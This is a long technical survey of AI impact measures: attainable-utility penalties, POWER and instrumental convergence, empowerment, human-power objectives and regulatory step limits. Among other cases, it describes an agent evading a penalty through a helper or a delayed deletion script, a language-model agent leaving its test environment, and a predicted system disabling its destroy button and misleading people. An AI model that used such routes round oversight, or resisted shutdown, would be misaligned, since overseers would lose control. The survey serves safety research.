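The strength of the penalty, λ, had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary attainable utility to zero and made the penalty equal to the scale. The agent's net reward for finishing was then 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1. When λ was too small, the agent caused side effects again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

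### Results in SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test, with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. An agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, while the experimenters measure how much it disturbs patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward. Wainwright and Eckersley, who designed the test, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that penalties such as AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

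Turner and colleagues addressed this in 2020. They could no longer learn values for random rewards over every possible view of the grid, so they generated a single auxiliary reward automatically. They recorded what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps, then trained a network to compress each view into one number, which served as the reward. The agent trained for a million steps to learn how much of this reward it could attain, then for another 3.9 million to learn its real task under the penalty. They compared it with an agent trained on the same tasks without a penalty, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

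| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The agent with the penalty did better on two of the four tasks, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn, in which case some of the improvement did not come from caution.

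A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start, led to fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks in the table, where almost nothing changed unless the agent changed it. When yellow cells appeared by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP had the advantage of leaving the agent free to move things it could put back.

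There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the percentages. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, although AUP caused fewer than PPO even at its worst setting. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the standard settings cut side effects to just over half of PPO's, rather than 28%. Raising λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving.

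Adding more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well, but four or eight worked worse, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They suspected that one was enough because destroying a pattern lowers attainable utility for almost any goal.

Later work has mostly kept the idea and changed the details. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines the penalty with a theory of when agents seek power. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts AUP to agents that can observe only part of their surroundings. The adapted penalty is one of five components in the agent's objective, alongside deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness and the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the attainable utilities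 with arbitrary scoring functions, such as a smaller model's rating of each proposed action.

### POWER, an average over many goals

AUP compares two actions using whatever auxiliary rewards the designer supplies. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a score for how much a state lets an agent do in general. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and being tied to a chair takes it away. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

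POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of (V_R(s) − R(s)).

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The remainder is a discounted total of rewards that starts one step later. Dividing by γ removes the discount for that first step, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step. Without this last factor, the score would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1. The formula then averages over a probability distribution of reward functions, which represents the range of goals the agent might have.

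Suppose each state of the file server has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As the discount approaches 1, the agent's travelling time stops mattering, so it goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). The scores are therefore:

| State | Places the agent can end up | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| S | 13 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| L (scratch folder) | 9 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
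| R (production folder) | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| R1 (backup made) | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| R2 (database deleted) | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Moving to L reduces the agent's POWER very little, and moving to R reduces it rather more. Like the penalty with a separate reward for every state, POWER doesn't distinguish a backup from a deletion.

The agent's patience also affects the ranking. The scores of L and R don't change with the discount, because everything the agent can reach from them is one step away. But when the discount is close to 0, only the next step matters, and the score of S falls to 3/4, below L's.

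The distribution of rewards matters even more. If every reward function in it gives a reward of 1 in R2 and 0 elsewhere, then R2 has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues say that the measure is sensitive to the choice of distribution. Their theorem is an attempt at a result that holds for any distribution.

### What the theorem proves

Some AI researchers expect that very capable agents will seek power whatever their goals, because power is useful for almost anything. Others think this view wrongly attributes human instincts to machines. Turner and colleagues set out to prove that the tendency can come from the structure of an environment, without assuming anything human about the agent.

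They needed a definition of "most goals" that doesn't depend on a distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most goals, in their sense, if for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

The version of the theorem that applies to the file server has two conditions on a choice between actions A and B. The options after A must include a copy of the options after B, meaning that swapping states in pairs turns every course of action available after B into one available after A. Each set of options must also be reachable only through the action that leads to it. If both conditions hold, then at every discount rate, the action with more options is optimal for most goals.

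The proof matches reward functions in pairs. On the server, swapping R with L, R1 with L1 and R2 with L2 turns everything the agent can do in the production folder into something it can do in the scratch folder. Swapping the rewards in the same way turns any reward function that favours R into a partner that favours L. Some reward functions that favour L have no partner that favours R, because six of the scratch folder's arrangements have no counterpart in the production folder.

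Assigning thirteen different rewards to the thirteen states in every possible order gives the exact proportions for a patient agent. The best state is in the scratch folder or one of its arrangements in 9/13 of the orders, is R, R1 or R2 in 3/13, and is S in the remaining 1/13.

Exact copies at every discount are rare outside small examples. The paper's main theorem needs less symmetry because it covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. It compares the patterns an agent could settle into and ignores how the agent gets there. Its best-known consequence is that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, provided that shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave and that the agent could settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

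By the same count, a patient agent on the file server would avoid R2 in twelve of the thirteen orders, so a tendency to keep options open would usually protect the database. Seeking POWER isn't harmful in itself, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when it takes power away from others. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. They expect the main conclusions to apply to trained systems, but they haven't proved it.

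The main philosophical objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting reassigned goals, because an agent pursues the goals it has. Thorstad (2026) makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could have had the opposite preference, but not easily, and adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. The theorem then implies that most goals favour going there, so either adding harmless states solves the shutdown problem or the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Replying to an earlier version of this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that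 random goals are a reasonable way to represent ignorance of an agent's real ones. On that assumption, Tarsney proves that an agent is more likely to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and more. But many pairs of options can't be ranked in this way without knowing something about the agent's goals, and Tarsney thinks the result is most informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power. Tarsney doesn't argue that trained systems have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's objection still seems logically right to me, and applying the theorem to those systems needs a separate argument about training.

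### Acting through a helper

AUP and POWER both measure what the agent itself could achieve. An agent could therefore keep its own measured ability constant while building another agent to act for it. Stuart Armstrong develops this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

In Armstrong's example, an agent on a grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, and the parts of a second robot are lying nearby. The agent assembles the second robot except for its legs, programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever suits the agent, and finally attaches the legs. At every stage, the agent could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. The agent then does nothing. Because AUP compares each action with doing nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever the second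 robot does.

The same thing could happen on the file server. Suppose that from S the agent can start a script that pauses for one step and then deletes the database, unless the agent moves to R to make a backup. Under the auxiliary reward for R1, starting the script and waiting are both worth 7.29, because an agent pursuing that reward could still reach R1 after starting the script, so the penalty is zero. The agent then waits, and the script deletes the database.

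Simulating several steps of inaction would catch this script, because the simulation would include the deletion, but it wouldn't catch a script that waited until after the simulation ended. Even when the comparison follows inaction all the way, Armstrong finds that helpers still allow an agent to become more powerful than the penalty is supposed to permit, though not less powerful. In one example, the helper takes a short cut past the red button, a route the agent would be penalized for taking. The agent's own distance from the button never changes, and it has no control over the helper, so its measured ability doesn't increase. This is a bigger problem for AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, which tries to keep states within reach.

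The agent can also lower the penalty without a helper by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. For example, if it disabled its ability to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader suggested that a robust measure would need to include specific facts about the environment, much as people use complicated rules to decide when parents are responsible for what a child breaks. Another replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. The SafeLife results support the claim about simple measures, but they don't address Armstrong's point because no agent in SafeLife could build a helper.

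A more direct fix is to use the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward. A helper that made the agent much better at its task would then raise the quantity that the penalty measures. However, this version loses most of the protection against side effects, since breaking a vase may not affect the task. It also still gives no penalty for doing nothing, so an agent that avoided a penalty while building a helper could then leave it running without one.

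*Tackling the subagent problem* observes that building a helper tends to get round many kinds of restriction besides penalties, including a rule that an AI must stay inside a certain space. Proofs about unsafe states are less vulnerable to this, because the unsafe set describes the agent's surroundings and not its abilities. The worst-case recursion counts a deleted database as unsafe whether the agent or a script deleted it, as long as the model includes the script.

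## Counting an agent's options in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, whatever its goals might be. It doesn't need a set of reward functions, as attainable utility and POWER do, or a list of unsafe states, as a safety proof does.

In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity to explain why a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. They argued that all three have more options. Players of the board game Othello had already found that, other things being equal, having more moves available is an advantage.

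Counting actions isn't enough to measure an agent's options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used a measure from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

### Actions as messages

Suppose the file server is in state S and the agent wants to send a message to a colleague, who will see only which state the server is in two steps later. They agree beforehand on what each state means. The agent can leave the server in any of thirteen states, so it can send any of thirteen messages. If the server starts in R1, the colleague will find it in R1 whatever the agent does, so the agent can't send anything. Empowerment is the amount of information an agent could send this way.

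The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely states takes three such questions, or 3 bits. When the states aren't equally likely, the general formula is the entropy

H(X) = −(the sum, over all states x, of p(x) × log₂ p(x)),

where X is the state that the colleague finds and p(x) is the probability that it is x. Write A for the agent's sequence of actions. The mutual information between the two is

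I(A; X) = H(X) − H(X | A).

H(X) is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who doesn't know what the agent did. H(X | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know, and it comes entirely from chance. Subtracting H(X | A) from H(X) leaves the uncertainty that depends on the agent's choice.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If it chooses among them evenly, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because it so rarely picks the odd one out. If it picks the odd one half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which better reflects the fact that it can bring about either of two results. The highest value that any choice of probabilities can give is called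 the channel capacity, and this is what Klyubin and colleagues use. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

E_n(s) = the maximum, over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, of I(A; X),

where the agent starts in s and X is the state after the nth action. In the basic version, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and can't react to what happens along the way.

Klyubin and colleagues measured X at the agent's own sensor instead of in the world. Your ability to make a particular neuron fire, for example, doesn't add to your empowerment if you never perceive the result, even if a neurosurgeon might see it. This makes sense for a theory of animal behaviour but much less for safety, where the measure should use the state of the world. If the file server displayed the same "done" message after a backup and after a deletion, the agent's empowerment in the production folder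 would fall from 1.58 bits to 1, although it could delete the database as easily as before.

### The link with reachable sets

When every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach at step n. The proof, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give in an introduction to the subject also called *Empowerment*, takes three steps:

- Knowing the actions fixes the final state, so H(X | A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(X).
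- If the agent can reach N states at step n, H(X) is at most log₂ N, and it equals log₂ N only when all N states are equally likely.
- The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing each of these sequences with probability 1/N.

So E_n(s) = log₂ N. On the file server, this gives:

| Starting state | Steps | States reachable at the last step | Empowerment in bits |
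|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| S | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| L (scratch folder) | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| R (production folder) | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| R1 or R2 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

These are also the numbers of states the agent can reach within the given number of steps, because it can always wait. If it couldn't wait, it could reach only ten states at exactly step 2, and its empowerment would be 3.32 bits. In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) also tried counting the states that an agent passes through along the way. They note that this is a somewhat different quantity. This count corresponds to the cumulative reachable set, which is usually the right set to use for safety.

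The identity makes empowerment easy to interpret, but it also exposes a weakness, since the formula uses only the number of states, not how harmful they are. Forbidding deletion and forbidding the harmless arrangement L3 each lower the agent's two-step empowerment from 3.70 bits to 3.58. A designer who kept the agent out of any folder with a one-step empowerment above 2 bits would close the scratch folder and leave the production folder open.

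### Why luck adds so little

Empowerment and reachability give different values once actions have uncertain results. Suppose again that the designer has removed the delete action and that the backup misfires once in 100 times, destroying the database. From R, the agent can reach three states, and the logarithm of three is 1.58. But it has only two choices. If it waits, the colleague finds R, and if it makes a backup, the colleague finds R1 or, rarely, R2. The colleague can always tell which action the agent took, but the agent can't choose whether the backup misfires. Its empowerment is therefore exactly 1 bit, the same as with a perfectly reliable backup.

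If the designer restores the delete action, the agent can choose R2, and its empowerment rises to 1.56 bits. This is slightly below 1.58 because a colleague who finds R2 can no longer be certain whether the agent deleted the database or tried to back it up.

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states that an agent can bring about. An action that led at random to one of a thousand states would add a thousand states to the reachable set but only one to the effective number. This makes sense for measuring control but not for measuring danger. The worst-case reach probability does include the misfire, at 0.01.

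### What an agent could control and what it does control

So far, empowerment has described what an agent could do from a state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of behaving actually produces. A state's potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any behaviour could achieve from it. In their example, a hiker at the peak of a mountain has high potential empowerment because they could take any of several trails. The hiker's effective empowerment depends on whether their choices actually lead down different trails.

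On the file server, an agent in S has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits over two steps. If it goes to the scratch folder and picks one of the eight arrangements uniformly at random, its effective empowerment is 3 bits. If it always writes the third arrangement, its effective empowerment is 0, because its actions never vary and so carry no information. An agent that always deletes the database also scores 0.

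That last case rules out effective empowerment as a safety bound. A bound has to cover every policy the agent might come to follow, so it must use potential empowerment. The estimate of potential empowerment must also never be too low, but the available methods tend to underestimate it.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a set of "skills", which are policies whose outcomes are as easy to tell apart as possible, and use them to estimate the agent's empowerment in each state. In theory, the estimate is a lower bound on the true value. A low estimate may mean that the agent has few options, or only that training hasn't found them. Random sampling has the same problem. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues report that sampling action sequences in a Minecraft-like world sometimes missed whole regions that the agent could reach only by starting with a very specific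 series of actions, such as crossing a bridge.

Most research on empowerment aims to increase it. Ji, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy to seek states from which the skills could do the most, and tested it in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight enemies. They measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, since otherwise the agent might have been rewarded for being able to lower its own health. Although they gave the agent no goal, it learned early in training to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when the enemies come out.

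These habits are useful in a game but would be worrying in an AI system with access to real resources, particularly because an agent that maximises empowerment would have a reason to resist being switched off. Salge, Glackin and Polani equate zero empowerment with death and expect such an agent to avoid it.

### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Effective empowerment is still useful for describing how an agent behaves. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimate it from transcripts with a method called EELMA. They hoped to measure general ability without writing a benchmark, and perhaps to notice abilities that a benchmark would miss.

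The method estimates how much an agent's latest action helps predict what it will observe some steps later. A pretrained language model first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get nearly the same numbers. Two networks then try to identify the real later observation among decoys taken from other runs. One network receives only the current observation, while the other also receives the action. The estimate is the average gap between their scores, and a large gap in favor of the second network means the action made a difference.

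Song and colleagues first tested this in two games where they could calculate the right answer. In one, the agent moved around a small grid, pushing boxes out of its way. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The estimates for individual states tracked the true values well, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. The estimates stayed accurate when another model reworded every observation, while a simpler method based on counting became much less accurate. Agents that weren't prompted to reason step by step had much less influence, at 0.01 bits instead of 0.19 in the grid and 0.09 instead of 0.29 in the Tower of Hanoi.

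They then compared the estimates with task performance in WebArena, a set of imitation websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen2.5 model. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimates also earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, possibly because reasoning about prices was harder there than navigating. Across all sixteen pairs of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which is better than simpler measures such as the number of different pages an agent visited, but a weak basis for ranking agents.

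The same thing happened in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, the larger models scored higher on both empowerment and reward. On retail tasks, which every model almost always failed, the smaller models scored higher on empowerment. They made up many different invalid tool calls and got back many different error messages, so their actions affected what they saw next without helping them complete the task.

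One of the failures looks more like a success for safety. On WebArena's imitation of Reddit, the Qwen model did poorly but had a high empowerment score. In about 40% of its runs, it left the test environment for external sites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because leaving had nothing to do with the task, but anyone trying to limit what an agent can reach would want to know about it.

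In their last experiment, they looked at individual moments. They stopped logging the agent in automatically on a shop's administration site, so it had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative average shows how rough the estimates are. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a username alone doesn't give access to anything.

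Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such scores to spot an agent gaining access to something important, without anyone having listed those events in advance. This is promising, but the score has the same problem here as with the agent that always deletes the database, because it compares what follows the chosen action with what usually follows from the same state. If an agent typed the right password every time, logging in would be the usual result, and its action would score 0 under the exact definition. An agent that gains access reliably may therefore be harder to notice than one that often fails. The login stood out in this experiment because the transcripts contained 265 invalid password entries alongside 244 valid ones.

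### Protecting people's power instead

Designers can also use these measures to give an AI system the job of preserving other people's options. Game designers have tried a simple version. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues describe computer-controlled companions that try to keep the player's empowerment high and therefore shoot enemies trying to kill the player.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, think channel capacity is the wrong measure for this purpose. It has no clear connection with what people want to achieve, and it ignores their mistakes. They developed a replacement, which they revised in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It starts from a large set of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. The AI system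 doesn't try to guess which goal is the real one. For each goal g, it calculates the person's chance of attaining it:

C_g(s) is 1 if the goal is attained in s. Otherwise, it is γ times the expected value of C_g in the next state, or 0 if there is no next state.

Here γ is the discount. The expected value depends on how this person would behave if they wanted g, mistakes included, and on what the AI system and everyone else would do. The person's power is then

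I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C_g(s)^ζ.

A person who can choose among k separate goals, and is certain to attain the one they choose, has log₂ k bits of power, the same value that empowerment gives. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting at 2, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. At that setting, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Channel capacity would be 1 bit in both cases.

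To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI),

which gives most weight to whoever has the least power. With ξ = 1, taking away someone's last bit can't be justified by any gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit. It can be justified by gains to two others, if each goes from 1 bit to more than 2. A larger ξ gives stronger protection. They aggregate over time and uncertain outcomes in a similar spirit, and have the AI system favour higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest, because the formula has probably missed something that matters.

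A 2025 experiment used a small grid in which a locked door, which a simulated person couldn't open, separated the person from part of the map. A simulated robot learned by trial and error to increase the person's power, with every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It learned to move because standing in the doorway would block the person as effectively as the lock did. This is a nice result, but it comes from one map and one simulated person.

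Heitzig and Potham used very simple mathematical models to work out the rest of the system's likely behaviour. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as it could, while theirs would stop adding them when the extra options caused too many mistakes. For someone who picks the option they want 88% of the time from a menu of two, but only 60% from a menu of six, the best menu has about six options.

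It would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, obeying at once gives a discounted chance of success of 0.89. Asking once raises this to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and the chance of a mistaken answer.

Choosing the set of goals is the hard part. Suppose a person is using the file server and each of its thirteen states is one possible goal. An AI system reduces the person's power from 3.70 bits to 0 whether it deletes the database or makes a backup, because the person can't undo either action. If the designer adds seven goals that are attained in R1 but not in R2, the person has 3 bits after a backup and still 0 after a deletion. So the formula can protect the database only if the designer has already decided that people are likely to want one, just as someone has to choose the weights for relative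 reachability.

Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham predict is also troubling. They expect their system to mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It might acquire more power than it gives to anyone, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because it could never help again once destroyed. It might disable the pause button too if it thought its help was valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. But the system would be relying on its own estimate of how useful it is, and an error in that estimate is one of the main reasons anyone would want to press either button.

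They also mention using the measure as a constraint that forbids an AI system with some other task from ever letting human power fall below its starting level. In principle, a filter could enforce this on an agent that nobody had trained to care about it. However, in some situations no available action may satisfy the constraint.

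## Limiting the number of steps instead of the states

Every method so far needs some description of the agent's surroundings, such as a list of unsafe states or a set of goals that people might have. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, holds that nobody can supply one for the worst harms, human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, because nobody knows in enough detail what might trigger them. A designer therefore can't tell which features of the world to monitor, and monitoring all of them is impossible. But the designer does know which actions the agent can take, and software can record each one as the agent takes it. Osogami therefore proposes that regulators limit how many actions in a row an agent may take without human involvement.

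A limit on steps would apply to any agent, however its developer built it, and would still apply if the operator changed the model. It doesn't require a list of harms or depend on training the agent to avoid anything.

Regulators already use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami thinks this misses much of the danger from agents, which get a lot of their ability from reasoning and planning while they run. Limiting computation while an agent runs has its own problems, because some models need much less computation to reason than others and an agent can save the results of one run for use in another.

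### From T−1 actions to T

Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its existential risk is low, and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Remove every action that is dangerous in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. What remains, such as searching the web or writing a document, is harmless when the agent does it once in a normal state.
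2. A long series of harmless actions can still change the world until the next one is dangerous, so regulators have to consider whole sequences.
3. Collect experience until there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever normal state the agent starts in.
4. One more harmless action should not turn a very low risk into an unacceptable one, so allow T actions.
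5. After T actions, the agent must stop or continue under careful human supervision.

If sequences of T actions prove strongly acceptable in use, regulators can then allow T+1.

The step limit T works like the horizon in a reachability calculation. On the original file server, a limit of one action would protect the database, but a limit of two would not. Osogami claims that a higher limit makes more outcomes possible, including more bad ones, but doesn't claim that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

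Ignoring the starting state is a large simplification. Osogami defends it by pointing out that some systems, called ergodic, settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start, but concedes that real environments rarely behave this way. The defence also seems weak because Osogami's subject is permanent disasters, and in an ergodic system, as researchers usually define it, every mistake can be undone.

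### What evidence could cover every sequence

The third step requires evidence about all sequences of a given length. An agent with ten possible actions has ten billion sequences of length ten and 10^100 of length 100. Experience covers only the sequences that agents chose. The same problem arose in Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, where 4,000 clean episodes gave no sign of a hazard that an adversarial controller then exploited every time.

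Even for the sequences that agents do choose, ruling out a rare catastrophe takes an enormous number of runs. If N independent runs pass without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per run is about 3/N. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the user sends about four prompts and the agent carries out a run of actions after each, for a total of roughly 1.6 million runs. None of them caused a global catastrophe, but this only puts the upper limit at about two in a million per run. At a million runs a day, that limit would still allow nearly two catastrophes a day.

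Osogami also warns that an agent may recognise a test and behave well until its operators deploy it. The same worry applies to short sequences. An agent that needed fifty actions to do something terrible might have no reason to misbehave in the first 49, so sequences of that length would show nothing wrong. Osogami's condition deals with this because it covers every sequence the agent could carry out, not only those it chose, but experience can't establish that the condition is true.

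### When one more action makes the difference

The fourth step assumes that risk doesn't jump. In an appendix, Osogami imagines an unknown danger score g for each sequence, which is acceptable if its score is 0 or less. The assumption is that for any two sequences x and y,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the distance between them. If distance means the difference in length, a sequence with a score of −1 can gain one more action and still score no more than 0.

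Taken literally, the formula also implies that all sequences of the same length are equally dangerous, since the distance between them is 0. Applying it only to the most dangerous sequence of each length would fix this. The assumption is then that the worst case gets worse gradually as sequences get longer.

Evidence about nine steps is sometimes a good guide to ten. On the file server without a delete action, each backup has a 1% chance of destroying the database, so every extra step raises the worst-case reach probability by at most 0.01.

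Suppose instead that backups are reliable but the disk has room for only twenty. The server makes room for the next one by deleting the oldest file, which is the database. If the agent starts in the production folder, every sequence of twenty actions is safe, but a sequence of 21 backups destroys the database. No amount of evidence about sequences of twenty actions would reveal the danger.

A human check after the twentieth backup might not help either. If the person saw nothing wrong and restarted the count, the agent's next action would delete the database. To prevent that, the person would have to notice that the disk was full, which means observing the state. As with any finite horizon, the limit also does not cover harm that occurs after the last action.

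Osogami accepts that the assumption needs empirical support and describes the proposal as a baseline for further research. Compute thresholds rely on the similar reasoning that a model trained with 10^25 operations is acceptable because models trained with 10^24 have been safe. Anyone who rejects the argument for action sequences should probably be uneasy about those thresholds too.

Raising the limit one action at a time is also slow. If regulators required a month of clean experience for each extra action, going from 10 to 1,000 would take more than 82 years. Doubling the limit every month would take seven months, but would require a much stronger assumption about how gradually risk increases. Osogami wants progress to be slow because agents act faster and on a larger scale than people, which leaves less time to correct mistakes.

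### What the regulator would receive

Under one version of the proposal, a developer or deployer would submit three things:

- **Action space:** the actions that the agent may take without a human.
- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence allowed before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the developer counts its length.
- **Safety evidence:** test results and records of past use that support the safety of shorter sequences.

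The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. An agent that controls physical equipment would probably get a lower limit than one that writes documents. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective rewards it for doing so. For an untrusted agent, putting the counter in the software that executes its tool calls would be safer, because the limit would then not depend on the agent's motives.

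European law currently sets no such limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act doesn't define an agent, and that its phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers systems ranging from those that need confirmation for each action to those that are fully autonomous. In Osogami's terms, this range includes every limit from one action to infinity. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, raises the option of requiring human approval for certain types of action, regardless of how many other actions the agent has taken.

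### Several agents at once

Ten agents with a limit of 100 actions each can take 1,000 actions between them. If one agent can pass its results to another, counting their actions separately would make the limit easy to avoid. Osogami therefore proposes representing their joint behaviour as an action graph, which records each action and how the actions depend on one another. Regulators could allow graphs of N actions once they had enough evidence that all graphs of N−1 actions were strongly acceptable.

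A central controller can keep this count for the agents it directs. Agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, since nobody knows in advance that their actions belong in the same graph. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits by agents that appear to have coordinated through a public website in May and June 2026. Nobody noticed until late August. Joining all agents that read and write the same websites into one graph would cover such cases, but the graph would soon include most agents on the internet and exceed any useful limit.

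### What counts as one action

A limit on the number of actions restricts an agent little unless the size of an action is also fixed. If an agent may take T actions, and each action can run a script of up to m commands, the agent can do anything that m × T separate commands could do. A limit of ten actions with scripts of a hundred commands therefore permits a thousand commands. On the file server, starting from S, an agent limited to one action could delete the database by running a two-line script that enters the production folder and deletes the database there.

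Smaller units cause the opposite problem. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) groups 138 tasks into 32 realistic scenarios. A scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. The same work is therefore about 11,000 times as long when measured in tokens as in tool calls.

More capable agents may also need fewer actions. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go, where a person would revise it repeatedly. If later agents do more with each action, a step limit based on experience with earlier agents will restrict them less, even if the limit itself stays the same.

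Osogami responds by counting only a designated class of actions, such as calls to other software and interactions with people or physical systems, and ignoring tokens and internal reasoning. This works well against the problem of counting units that are too small. It could also work for scripts if the regulator counted each of a script's outside effects instead of the single call that started it. But counting effects still doesn't measure their size, since one database command can delete a single record or all of them.

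Osogami lets developers and deployers define the actions in the class and how to count them, reasoning that they will want definitions that let the agent do useful work. The same incentive would lead them to define large actions, because more work would then fit within the limit.

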